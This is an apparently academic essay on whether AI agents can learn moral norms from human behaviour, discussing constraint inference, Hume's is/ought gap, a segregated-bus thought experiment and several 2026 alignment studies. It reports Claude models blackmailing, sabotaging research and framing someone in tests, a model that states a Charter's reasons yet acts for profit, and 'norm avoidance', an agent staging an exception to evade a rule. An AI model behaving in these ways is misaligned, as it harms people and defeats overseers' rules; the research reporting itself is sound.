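An explicit norm is easier to inspect, discuss and correct than a table of penalties. But a formula for "never be on the grass" still leaves out the reason, which might be seedlings or graves, and it applies equally in winter and spring. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a system that stores the reasons too. Its moral reasoning uses Horty's default logic and is kept separate from the part that pursues the task. When the system does something wrong, an adviser tells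 it what it should have done and why.

Their example is an AI therapist that protects its patients' private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The system keeps his location private and does nothing. The adviser replies that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable, so the system adds a default for foreseeable harm and ranks it above the one for privacy. This single correction also covers other foreseeable harms in other places. But if the patient also asks the system not to intervene, two defaults conflict and neither ranks above the other. The part of the system that pursues the therapeutic goals then makes the choice. The system also relies on the adviser to supply its reasons rather than inferring them from anyone's conduct.

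### Learning the reason from the lapses

A defender of constraint inference could reply that behaviour sometimes reveals the reason for a norm, because people stop following it when the reason no longer applies. If the walkers start crossing in December, when the new grass is strong, seedlings become a much better explanation than graves. Suppose people cross an unprotected lawn 88 per cent of the time, as in the original example, and a burial ground one time in 200. A single winter crossing is then 176 times as likely if the norm was protecting seedlings as it is if the norm protects graves.

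This reply is right that a learner that considers both explanations and has recordings from every season could often choose between them. But people might also cross in December because the porter is on holiday, or because the rule was meant to keep noise away from the windows during exams. Each of these explanations predicts the same crossings but a different answer about the drone. When a rule's reason never lapses, the recordings contain no such clue. If nobody ever crosses, the monks are a good explanation, but so is a permanent dislike of grass.

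Another reply is that many people follow norms they cannot explain. A new student may keep off the lawn simply because walking on it is not done, and would still accept criticism for crossing it. That is enough for what Hart called the internal aspect of a rule. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of the student.

But the student's norm is connected to reasons that other people know. If she wants to fly a drone, she can ask the porter, and she will understand that his answer about the monks settles other questions too. She would also see why it matters if somebody proved that the graves were empty. A penalty of 4.3 has no such connection. The reply works better for conventions such as driving on the left, which need little reason beyond the fact that everyone else follows them. It works less well for moral norms, which depend on their reasons even if many people who follow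 them have forgotten those reasons.

### Explaining the principles to a language model

A more practical reply is that designers can supply the reasons in writing. Language models learn from text, so their developers can show them good conduct, explain the principles behind it, or both. Anthropic describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have in a document it calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this document in experiments on the kind of misconduct that Baum and colleagues cite. The paper attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which led models to fall back on what they had learned from fiction about AI.

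In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional training and then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In the first set of training examples, an assistant faced similar dilemmas and always refused to misbehave. For the second set, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the examples to consider its ethics and values, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these examples also refused, but it discussed why. In the third set, users rather than the assistant faced ethical problems, and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

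| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Correct conduct | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first two sets are the most relevant comparison, because the assistant refused in both. Showing what to do helped a little, and adding the reasons helped much more. But the instructions may have improved the examples in other ways, for instance by making the assistant more open with the people it worked for. The quality of the advice also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct rose to 19 per cent.

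In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers say they don't fully understand why these methods work, and that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

Training a model on documents that give reasons does not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents that showed AIs behaving well and gave their reasons for rejecting the alternative, and the other on documents in which AIs behaved badly. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But after both copies were trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning,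 the difference largely disappeared on tests unlike the documents, and the two did about equally well on tasks where they acted as agents. OpenAI used different documents from Anthropic and left out the usual safety training, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they suggest that reading about good reasons is not enough by itself.

### When the demonstrations fit two motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to the case of the seedlings and the graves. The researchers invented a port where AI clerks assign voyages to crews. A clerk could follow a Charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost, or could choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one of these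 motives. They then trained each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so no one could tell from the examples which motive was behind them.

When the two motives later conflicted, the copy trained on text about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, while the copy trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The demonstrations were compatible with either motive, and the text determined which one each copy followed. But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2 per cent of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the Charter, the first copy followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time. It retained its knowledge of the Charter, and its answers when questioned favoured rules over profit. Unlike the new student, who follows a norm without being able to state its reasons, this model could state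 the reasons but rarely acted on them.

The experiment also bears on whether a norm has to be something that can be traded off against other goals. After training on the ambiguous examples, the Charter model kept choosing the Charter's crew at about the same rate as the researchers raised that crew's price. Within the range they tested, it did not trade the Charter off against savings, which fits the limit that Baum and colleagues place on their argument. After the conflicting examples, the model chose the Charter's crew less often as the price rose. In a test with a different model, Baines and colleagues replaced imitation with rewards for the same ambiguous choices. When it answered without reasoning first, the model that had read the Charter documents followed the Charter only 8 per cent more than a comparison model, compared with 34 per cent more after imitation.

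Explained principles also extended only partly to new cases. In another test, the examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. A copy that had read about all seven followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a copy that had read unrelated text. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed clerks following those two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses. A reader who understood why the Charter existed should need fewer demonstrations, but the clauses are arbitrary in places (one breaks ties by a crew's number in a register), so knowing their purpose may not have helped much.

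Google DeepMind had a related problem in 2026 when it tried to teach traits to its model Gemini 3 Flash. When trained on many examples of the form "in this situation, do that", the model learned to do that in every situation. After seeing examples where asking for clarification was sensible, it asked for clarification even about "What is 1+1?" Early models could also name the desired traits before they reliably showed them. The description that worked best explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the researchers did not test whether this was why it worked.

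These experiments suggest that written reasons can do some of what demonstrations cannot, especially alongside examples that agree with them. But the original hope for constraint inference was to learn norms without anyone having to write them down, and relying on written reasons gives that up, because somebody has to know the reason for a norm and put it into words. Training also doesn't test whether the reason is a good one. In the port, documents about profit worked as well as documents about the Charter.

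## Can an accurate copy of human practice be morally correct?

Suppose a learner has overcome every difficulty so far and has correctly identified which norms people at the college follow, whom those norms bind, when other considerations override them, and what reasons people offer for them. The norms it has learned could still fail the last of the six tests, moral correctness. A perfect copy of the rule that reserved the lawn for men would fail it.

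### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. His point is usually put as a claim about logic, that factual premises alone never entail an "ought". Take this argument:

- Everyone at the college keeps off the lawn and believes that one ought to.
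- Therefore, one ought to keep off the lawn.

The premise contains the word "ought", but only in a report of what people believe, and they may be mistaken. The argument becomes valid if we add the bridging premise that people ought to do whatever their community believes they ought to do. But this is itself a claim about what people ought to do, so it needs its own defence.

Hume's claim that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" has exceptions if it is stated loosely. For example, "Few people tell the truth" logically implies "either some people don't tell the truth or deception is ethical", which contains a moral term. But the premise supports only the first half of that conclusion. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) therefore restrict the claim to conclusions that the premises support. They call deriving an "ought"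 from an "is" the "naturalistic fallacy", a term G. E. Moore coined in 1903 for a closely related mistake.

### The case against copying

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker work at American business schools, and they developed their argument against learning ethics purely from observation over several papers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Records of what people do, prefer and believe establish only facts about those people.
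2. Facts alone cannot ground a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. The obvious bridging premise, that machines ought to reflect observed human values, is unacceptable.
4. If designers select demonstrators for their good conduct, the ethics comes from the principles behind the selection.
5. So an ethical machine needs moral principles whose justification does not come from observation.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), by the same three, supports the third step by pointing out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism. The 2018 paper adds that the bridging premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they see in others. This is a good objection to copying what people do, but a weaker one to copying what they approve of, since someone who cheats on his taxes may well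 disapprove of cheating. Slavery is a harder example for copying approval, because so many people did approve of it.

*Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) asks what facts could justify the bridging premise. No facts could, but the same is true of any moral principle, including those the paper proposes. The paper bases its principles on the idea that if a reason justifies an act for one person, it justifies the act for anyone to whom the reason applies, which isn't a fact about behaviour either. So the objection shows that the bridging premise needs a moral defence, which it might have.

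The fourth step presents designers with a dilemma. A machine that learns from unselected demonstrators picks up bad conduct along with good, but to select demonstrators, somebody must first decide what good conduct is. Microsoft let its chatbot Tay learn from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and shut it down after it began to repeat racist and misogynistic remarks. A robotic wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers learned to keep to the right from well-behaved pedestrians, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker suspect that the jostling crowds of New York would have produced a "demon wheelchair". Choosing professional ethicists as demonstrators doesn't avoid the dilemma, because one would have to know what is right to check whether ethicists tend to be right. Studies also suggest that irrelevant factors sway ethicists' judgements about as much as other people's.

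The dilemma shows that selection requires a moral premise, but perhaps not that selection supplies all the moral content. Suppose the college has just discovered the monks' graves and nobody is sure how to behave around them. It tells its robot to copy three members of staff whom everyone regards as considerate. The college is relying on a principle, roughly that considerate people know how to treat the dead. But it may still learn something from the three staff members, such as whether it is all right to eat lunch near the graves.

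### A bus with reserved seats

Suppose a segregated city reserves the front four of each bus's ten rows for white passengers. When the back is full, Black passengers stand, even if front seats are free. Standing is worth 2 units less than sitting, the same difference as between the path and the lawn. If ten Black passengers in succession stand, the learner correctly infers, as it did about the grass, that something rules out the front seats.

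White passengers do sit there, so a learner that never forbids what a demonstrator did can find the rule only if its model includes each passenger's race. If the model includes race, the learner will recover the rule exactly. Watching people on different errands, in different weather and on different routes will only increase its confidence in that rule.

The rule also passes the first five tests. The driver treats a Black passenger in the third row as an offender, and white passengers appeal to the rule when they object. It extends easily to a new bus route. It may have exceptions that everyone understands, such as one for a Black nurse looking after a white child. Its supporters can give reasons for it, such as keeping order. Black passengers may comply only because they fear arrest, like the man who hands his money to Hart's gunman, but Hart allowed that a group can have a rule that some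 of its members reject.

A learner could notice that the rule disadvantages only Black passengers, but this is not enough to condemn the rule. Many buses now reserve seats for disabled passengers, which disadvantages only the other passengers. In both cases, one group leaves seats free for another, and a learner would represent the two rules in the same way except for the name of the group. To tell them apart, it would need to know that disabled passengers need seats more, which it could find out. It would also need to know that greater need is a good reason to reserve a seat and race is not, and the seating records contain nothing about that.

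More sophisticated methods have the same limitation. Kasenberg and colleagues give a norm a good score if the demonstrators break it much less than an agent acting at random would. To simplify, we can compare only how often passengers break each norm. A Black passenger who sat at random would be in the front rows 40 per cent of the time, but none sits there, so the difference is 40 percentage points. If people on this bus also think one should offer one's seat to the frail, but fail to do so 70 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a random agent, the difference is 25 points. The learner therefore has better evidence for segregation than for courtesy, because the police enforce segregation but not courtesy.

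### Practice as evidence

A defender of learning from behaviour can accept all this and still treat behaviour as evidence of what is right. A doctor's opinion that a treatment works is evidence that it does, even though the opinion doesn't make it work. Similarly, if people in nearly every society condemn breaking promises, this may be evidence that breaking them is wrong. This reply also needs a bridging premise, but only the much weaker one that people's norms tend to be right under certain conditions.

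Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss an eighteenth-century theorem by Condorcet that makes some of these conditions precise. It concerns a group voting on a question with one correct answer. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. Larger groups are more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never satisfy the original theorem's conditions, although versions with weaker conditions exist.

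Both conditions fail on the segregated bus. White passengers benefit from the rule, which gives them a motive to misjudge it, and most of them learned it from one another. People's tendency to treat whatever is common as right makes their judgements even less independent. Comparing distant societies would help, but not with errors that all humans share. The possibility of such errors is one reason to take seriously evolutionary debunking arguments, the topic of Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. These arguments hold that evolution shaped our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true.

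We also need a way to know whether people's norms tend to be right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that we can't assess the reliability of ethicists until we have identified valid principles in some other way. This seems too strict. Historians check a chronicle against events they know about from other sources, and if it is accurate about those, they give it some credence about the rest. We can likewise check a society's norms against cases we are sure about. If a city segregates its buses, its norms deserve little trust on any question about race, though they may still be a decent guide to promises. This check requires some moral knowledge, but far less than a complete theory.

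This reply most strongly supports norms that different societies reached independently and that require people to give something up for others who can't force them to, such as the norm of helping a lost child. Constraint inference is useful here because it estimates what people give up. The reply gives little support to norms by which one group benefits from another's compliance.

### When practice helps to make something right

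For some norms, practice is more than evidence. British drivers ought to keep left, and the reason is that other British drivers do. The argument has an "ought" among its premises:

- One ought not to endanger people needlessly.
- In Britain, driving on the right would endanger people, because everyone else keeps left.
- Therefore, in Britain one ought to keep left.

Moral philosophy alone can't supply the middle premise, but a learner can. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept this division of labour, in which a learner finds out what people do and a moral principle determines what follows from it. Their example is a driver who pulls out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. In some countries this is dangerous, while in others drivers expect it and make room. One of their principles permits an act only if the agent can rationally believe that the reasons for it would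 still hold if everyone who had those reasons did the same. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and he couldn't get away with it. The driver passes where pulling out is customary, because everyone already does it and the traffic still flows.

This principle alone would not condemn the segregated bus. White passengers could all claim the front seats on the ground that they were white, and the buses would still run, as they already did. To condemn it, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would need another of their principles, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent. So the independent principles also have to be the right ones.

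Coordination is a good reason for following one of several arrangements that would suit everyone about equally well, but not for an arrangement that sacrifices some people to others. If Britain switched to driving on the right, nobody would be much worse off once the change was complete. A segregationist might say that his rule solves a coordination problem too, since everyone knows where to sit and nobody argues. But if the city's white and Black passengers swapped places, the white passengers would be worse off.

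The reply therefore works for conventions such as which side of an escalator to stand on or what a flash of the headlights means. It doesn't work for the pointless norms that emerged in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, such as not moving while facing east, because they coordinate nothing. The lawn is a mixed case. One person's detour preserves the grass only if most others make it too, so the practice is part of the reason to keep off, but the grass also has to be worth having.

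### Fairness instead of truth

Following people's norms can also be defended on political grounds, without claiming that the norms are right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) agrees that a machine can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, since people could be mistaken. But he doubts that designers should try to identify the true moral theory and build it in. Even if they found it, they could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. They would then be using a powerful technology to impose their morality on others. Gabriel thinks they should look for principles that people with different moral outlooks could all accept as fair, possibly for different reasons. He gives the example of human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred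 and others because they think rights promote welfare.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that moral uncertainty leaves a gap in the justification for imposing constraints. If we knew for certain which constraints were correct, we could justify imposing them on that basis. Since we don't, democratic procedures might fill the gap by giving everyone affected a say, though Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about whether this works. They also note a tension between this argument and the one from Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that there is a correct answer to vote for. It is hard to defend majority judgement on the grounds that there may be no moral truth while also claiming that majorities tend to find it.

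Humility about moral truth gives a designer good reason not to impose her own views, but little reason to copy whatever people already do. A machine that assigned seats on a segregated bus according to custom would impose one group's view on another, however humble its designer was. Gabriel recognises this and says that designers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices, even widely supported ones.

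A vote can pass without the agreement of everyone it affects. In 1838, Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker cite this as evidence that voting is a poor guide to morality. A defender of fair procedures can reply that the vote was also unfair, because Black men had no say in it.

Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether current training methods meet this standard. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that, where people reasonably disagree, a system's controversial outputs are not made well supported or politically legitimate by collecting moral judgements from crowds, training on human feedback or training on a written constitution. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this mistakes the purpose of the methods, which is to put norms into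 a machine after somebody has chosen them. Either experts or the public could write a constitution, for example. Constraint inference likewise transfers the demonstrators' norms to a machine but does not determine who the demonstrators should be.

The political reply works best for norms that reasonable people disagree about and that leave nobody under anyone else's power. For instance, two colleges might have different noise rules, and a robot could follow each college's rule without deciding which is better.

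*Against Coercion* (2026) considers what would follow if moral truths were objective and an AI were a genuine moral agent. The AI could then discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and would disagree with us only where our values were wrong. Such an AI would have refused to enforce segregation. But its morality would come from its own reasoning, so this doesn't support copying human practice. Its designers would also have no simple way to tell who was mistaken when they and the AI disagreed.

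### Criticism within the practice

The strongest reply may be that seating records capture only a small part of what people in the segregated city do. Some passengers also complain, organise and preach against the rule, often appealing to principles that its supporters share. White passengers, for example, sit on a first-come, first-served basis among themselves, and may believe that people who pay the same fare deserve the same service. A learner trained on these arguments as well as the seating could detect that segregation conflicts with residents' other commitments, and might even classify the rule as wrong before most residents did.

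Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe tools that could help. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is the Tan who built the norm learner with Oldenburg.) One is abstract argumentation, which represents a debate as a set of arguments and records which ones attack which others. Roughly, an argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if other acceptable arguments defeat everything that does. Suppose the debate about the bus contains three arguments:

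- $A$: Black passengers should sit at the back, because that is the custom.
- $B$: Everyone who pays the same fare should have the same choice of seats.
- $C$: Mixed seating would cause fights.

If $B$ attacks $A$ and nothing attacks $B$, then $B$ is acceptable and $A$ is not. If $C$ attacks $B$ and nothing attacks $C$, then $B$ fails and $A$ is acceptable again. If $B$ and $C$ attack each other, there are two defensible positions, one for segregation and one against it. The result depends on which attacks succeed. A learner can record that segregationists thought $C$ defeated $B$ and that their opponents thought $B$ defeated $C$. But that record doesn't settle the original moral question of whether the threat of fights is a good enough reason to deny people equal treatment.

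Consistency also doesn't determine which rule should change. A city whose equal fares conflict with its segregated seating could open the front rows to everyone, or it could charge Black passengers less and keep the rows closed to them. Reformers usually think that one of these solutions is obviously better, and they are right, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which. If the authorities have silenced critics, there may also be few to learn from.

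Still, this reply handles the bus case better than the others do. It helps when an unjust norm depends on a false belief, such as that mixed buses would lead to violence, or conflicts with something its supporters would still accept on reflection. It also favours norms that have survived open criticism, including from the people they burden. But it can't help with an injustice that is consistent with everything a society believes.

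In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) doubts that behavioural data can ever be enough, because the same choice can come from deep conviction, a whim or a wish to fit in. Spizzirri thinks that assuming a moral framework and using data only to fill in the details merely moves the gap between "is" and "ought". That is true, but every argument for a moral conclusion has a moral premise, so it matters more whether the premise is good. Spizzirri recommends systems whose values keep developing in response to the people around them. A learner that kept updating would still have enforced segregation on buses until they were integrated, and only then dropped it.

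### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as driver or assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, respects its user's values without assuming that it knows them perfectly, and refuses to help harm other people. The proposal makes agreement easier, because people who will never agree on a complete morality may still agree on how a delivery robot should behave on a crowded path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, since people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like them.

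People's behaviour would still be evidence of what they care about, but it would not set the standard. When actual negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what people would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which some of them also worked on, treats familiar rules as the stored results of earlier bargains. Following a stored rule takes little effort, and a system should work out a new agreement only when the likely improvement justifies the extra work. On this view, a learned constraint has a modest role as a quick estimate of what people would accept.

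Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of an agreement $x$ by multiplying together what each person gains from it, compared with having no agreement:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x).$$

The product of people's gains favours arrangements in which everyone gains something. Suppose a white passenger and a Black passenger would each get 0 if there were no bus. A segregated bus is worth 4 to the white passenger and 1 to the Black passenger, while a bus with open seating is worth 3 to each. The products are 4 and 9, so open seating is preferred. But if the starting point is the segregated bus they already have, open seating leaves the white passenger 1 unit worse off, so he will refuse it. The result depends on the starting point, and existing practice may be an unfair one.

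Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement needs fair conditions, such as a fair starting position or a requirement to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, likewise suggest that Levine and colleagues' approach should centre on impartial deliberation. These conditions rule out the segregated bus, but they are moral conditions that nobody could infer from the seating records. They also mean that a stored rule deserves trust only if it came from something like a fair bargain, and a record of compliance doesn't show whether it did.

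Agreement-based standards work well for norms about sharing roads, queues and public spaces, where everyone affected can speak for themselves or be represented. They are less useful when some of those affected can't take part in a bargain. If the vegetarians in Dworkin's example are right, a standard for a robot butcher could satisfy every customer, farmer and shopkeeper and still be wrong, because the animals had no say in it.

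## What has to be added before a learned constraint can serve as a norm?

Designers who want an agent to follow norms rarely rely on behaviour alone. They also supply features, labels, answers to questions or written rules, and these additions are often what justify calling the result a norm. Readers can easily overlook how much designers supply, because their papers tend to emphasise what the agent learned.

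### Pac-Man without ghosts

In Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special capsule makes the ghosts edible for a short time. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues used, the player earns 10 points for eating a dot, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. The player loses 500 points when caught by a ghost and 1 point for each step. Good players therefore eat ghosts, but the researchers wanted their agent to learn from demonstrations that it shouldn't.

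Their system uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a constraint-following policy from 100 demonstrations by a player that avoids eating ghosts. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a second policy, trained only to score points. At each step, a component called the orchestrator chooses which policy makes the next move. The user sets a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the constraint counts in this choice. The researchers combined two policies because people who demonstrate the constraint well may be poor at demonstrating how to win.

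Over 100 games, the score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points out of a possible 2,170. The constraint-following policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 for a player that eats none. The combined agent ate many ghosts when the user's setting was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate settings above this threshold, the orchestrator used the score-maximising policy until a capsule made the ghosts edible, then switched to the constraint-following policy until the effect wore off. This is sensible because the agent can break the rule only while ghosts are edible.

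However, the demonstrations came from a program that the researchers had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. They replaced 3 per cent of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They also told the learner which four features could matter: dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. The learner therefore recovered a penalty that the researchers had chosen, using features that they had supplied. For the demonstration, the paper defines not eating ghosts as the desirable constraint. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, describes the same experiment. If the researchers had penalised left turns and listed them as a feature, the agent could have learned to avoid left turns in the same way, but nobody would have called that an ethical value.

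*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* also objects that the learned reward mixes a penalty for eating ghosts with points for eating dots and winning, because the demonstrator avoided eating ghosts but also played to win. The paper concludes that this mixture gives no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral. Designers could partly meet this objection by comparing this reward with the one Noothigattu and colleagues learned by the same method from ordinary games, which counted eating ghosts as a gain. The comparison would isolate the rule about ghosts, but it would not show that the rule was moral.

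*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) produced the same behaviour as the agent that learned to leave ghosts alone, but did so from stated norms that define benevolence and require Pac-Man to be benevolent. If someone asks why this agent spares ghosts, its designers can point to the requirement of benevolence, and the questioner can dispute whether that requirement covers ghosts.

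### Rules that people can read

People can also dispute a learned rule if they can read it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) turns inferred constraints into short logic programs. The method finds the best policy under the constraints learned so far and compares it with the demonstrations to infer another constraint. A rule-learning program then looks for general rules that forbid the inferred violations and allow what the demonstrators did. The actions these rules forbid are removed from the model, and the process repeats.

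The researchers tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players must never put a larger disc on a smaller one, and on simulated road junctions with traffic lights or priority to the right. Agents that started with the learned rules trained faster and broke no norms, even while exploring. The rules also carried over to similar environments.

Baert (2025) explains in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* that the rule learner also needs background knowledge and a "language bias", which limits the form its rules can take. If its vocabulary included grass but not graves, it could not learn a rule about graves. *ILCL* (2025) gives the learner more freedom by combining parts of candidate formulas without a fixed template, but it still needs basic terms from which to build the formulas.

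In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) express learned constraints as obligations and permissions. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, their learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators take different actions, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It forbids all other actions unless it receives instructions or evidence to the contrary.

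They tested this in a simulated supermarket with 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets. The demonstrator was a program trained with penalties for breaking norms such as those against shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. The learner found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 squares where it had a choice to make. With so few choices left, it reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training, whereas an unconstrained learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. The constrained learner also broke no norms.

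Most of these 278 "obligations" are probably just efficient steps towards the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner labels obligatory may simply be the best one. A second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing what changed between places that different shoppers visited. From two complete shopping trips, it inferred that shoppers must take a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying for one's shopping is a real norm, but buying something is only the usual purpose of the trip. Someone who came in to escape the rain and left with nothing would break three of the four obligations without doing anything wrong.

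Still, a shop manager could read this list and cross out the mistakes in a minute, which nobody could do with 278 arrows on a floor plan. The list lets someone who knows the difference between norms and habits separate them, though it doesn't separate them itself. The agent can also cite the list to explain its actions. Scheutz and Little imagine it saying, "I had to pay before leaving the store."

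### Asking about the cases left open

When demonstrations do not show how to resolve a conflict, a learner can use a person's feedback. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then shows someone pairs of recorded runs and has them pick the better one. It uses the answers to estimate how much weight to give each reward, and selects the pairs that should be most informative about those weights.

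In one test, an agent in a burning building had to divide its time between fighting the fire and rescuing six people. The designers supplied the reward for fighting the fire, and the agent inferred the reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations and from answers to comparison questions. A program supplied the answers, always choosing the option that saved more people and using firefighting only to break a tie. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 time steps on the fire. A second agent, which learned only from comparisons, received 1,000 answers and saved almost as many people, but spent just 12 steps on the fire. The test was somewhat unfair to the second agent, which had neither the demonstrations nor the supplied reward for firefighting. In another test, when the researchers made one in ten answers random, the first agent matched the intended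 priorities less well.

A learner can find out about exceptions much faster by asking than by waiting for one to occur. Suppose it has two equally likely theories about the college lawn. In the first, running across it to reach a sick student is 2 units better than going round, and in the second it is 2 units worse. Under the formula that Peschl and colleagues use, someone asked to compare the two routes would choose the better one with probability $e^{2}/(e^{2}+1)$, or about 0.88. One answer in favour of crossing raises the probability of the first theory from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent. Recordings of ordinary walks might not contain any emergencies. But someone has to think of asking about emergencies, or the learner has to come across one in its simulations.

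Asking about priorities also cannot remove a rule that all the experts share. In another test, an agent delivered packages in an area with people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases that broke if it stepped on them. One expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. To simulate a malicious user, the researchers trained an agent on the rewards learned from these two experts and answered all 25 questions in favour of breaking more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because the method can only combine the experts' rewards using non-negative weights, and both rewards were higher when the vases stayed intact.

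This is a useful safeguard if the experts are right. Peschl and colleagues note that it works only when every learned reward leads to safe behaviour. Suppose the experts were two bus conductors in a segregated city, one who valued punctuality and one who valued cleanliness, and both kept Black passengers out of the front seats. A reformer who answered every question in favour of open seating would have no more effect than the user who wanted broken vases. Adding a reward for some other task can weaken a shared rule, as happened with the vases when the agent gave more weight to deliveries. But the agent would then be breaking the rule to do more of the other task, not because the rule is unjust.

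### Stated norms and learned conduct

Designers can also state the norms and leave the agent to learn how to act on them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* proposes a system in which an agent learns its task by trial and error, supervised by programs called advisers that represent stakeholders such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. For each norm, the advisers use a graph of arguments about whether it applies. For example, a student's collapse would defeat the ban on crossing the lawn, but the fact that she was acting in a play would reinstate it.

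Writing such graphs by hand is laborious, so the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. This reverses the usual arrangement in constraint inference, where the rule is learned from data and people supply its exceptions. Starting with the rule helps because the learner can then identify which departures from it to examine. Labelled examples of when the rule applied are also much more informative than recordings of people walking.

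The thesis also identifies a new problem it calls norm avoidance. An agent that knows what makes a norm lapse may deliberately create those circumstances. A robot that has learned that people may walk on the lawn during a garden party could put out a folding table and a jug of lemonade, then cut across the grass. It would not have broken the rule as stated, but anyone who understood the purpose of the exception would reject its excuse.

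In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) ask people for values instead of rules. Someone first lists the values that matter, such as efficiency and sustainability when choosing a route. Experts then compare pairs of routes and indicate how much better one serves a particular value, and a neural network learns from these comparisons to score routes on each value. After this, the learner observes an individual's choices and infers how much weight that person gives each value.

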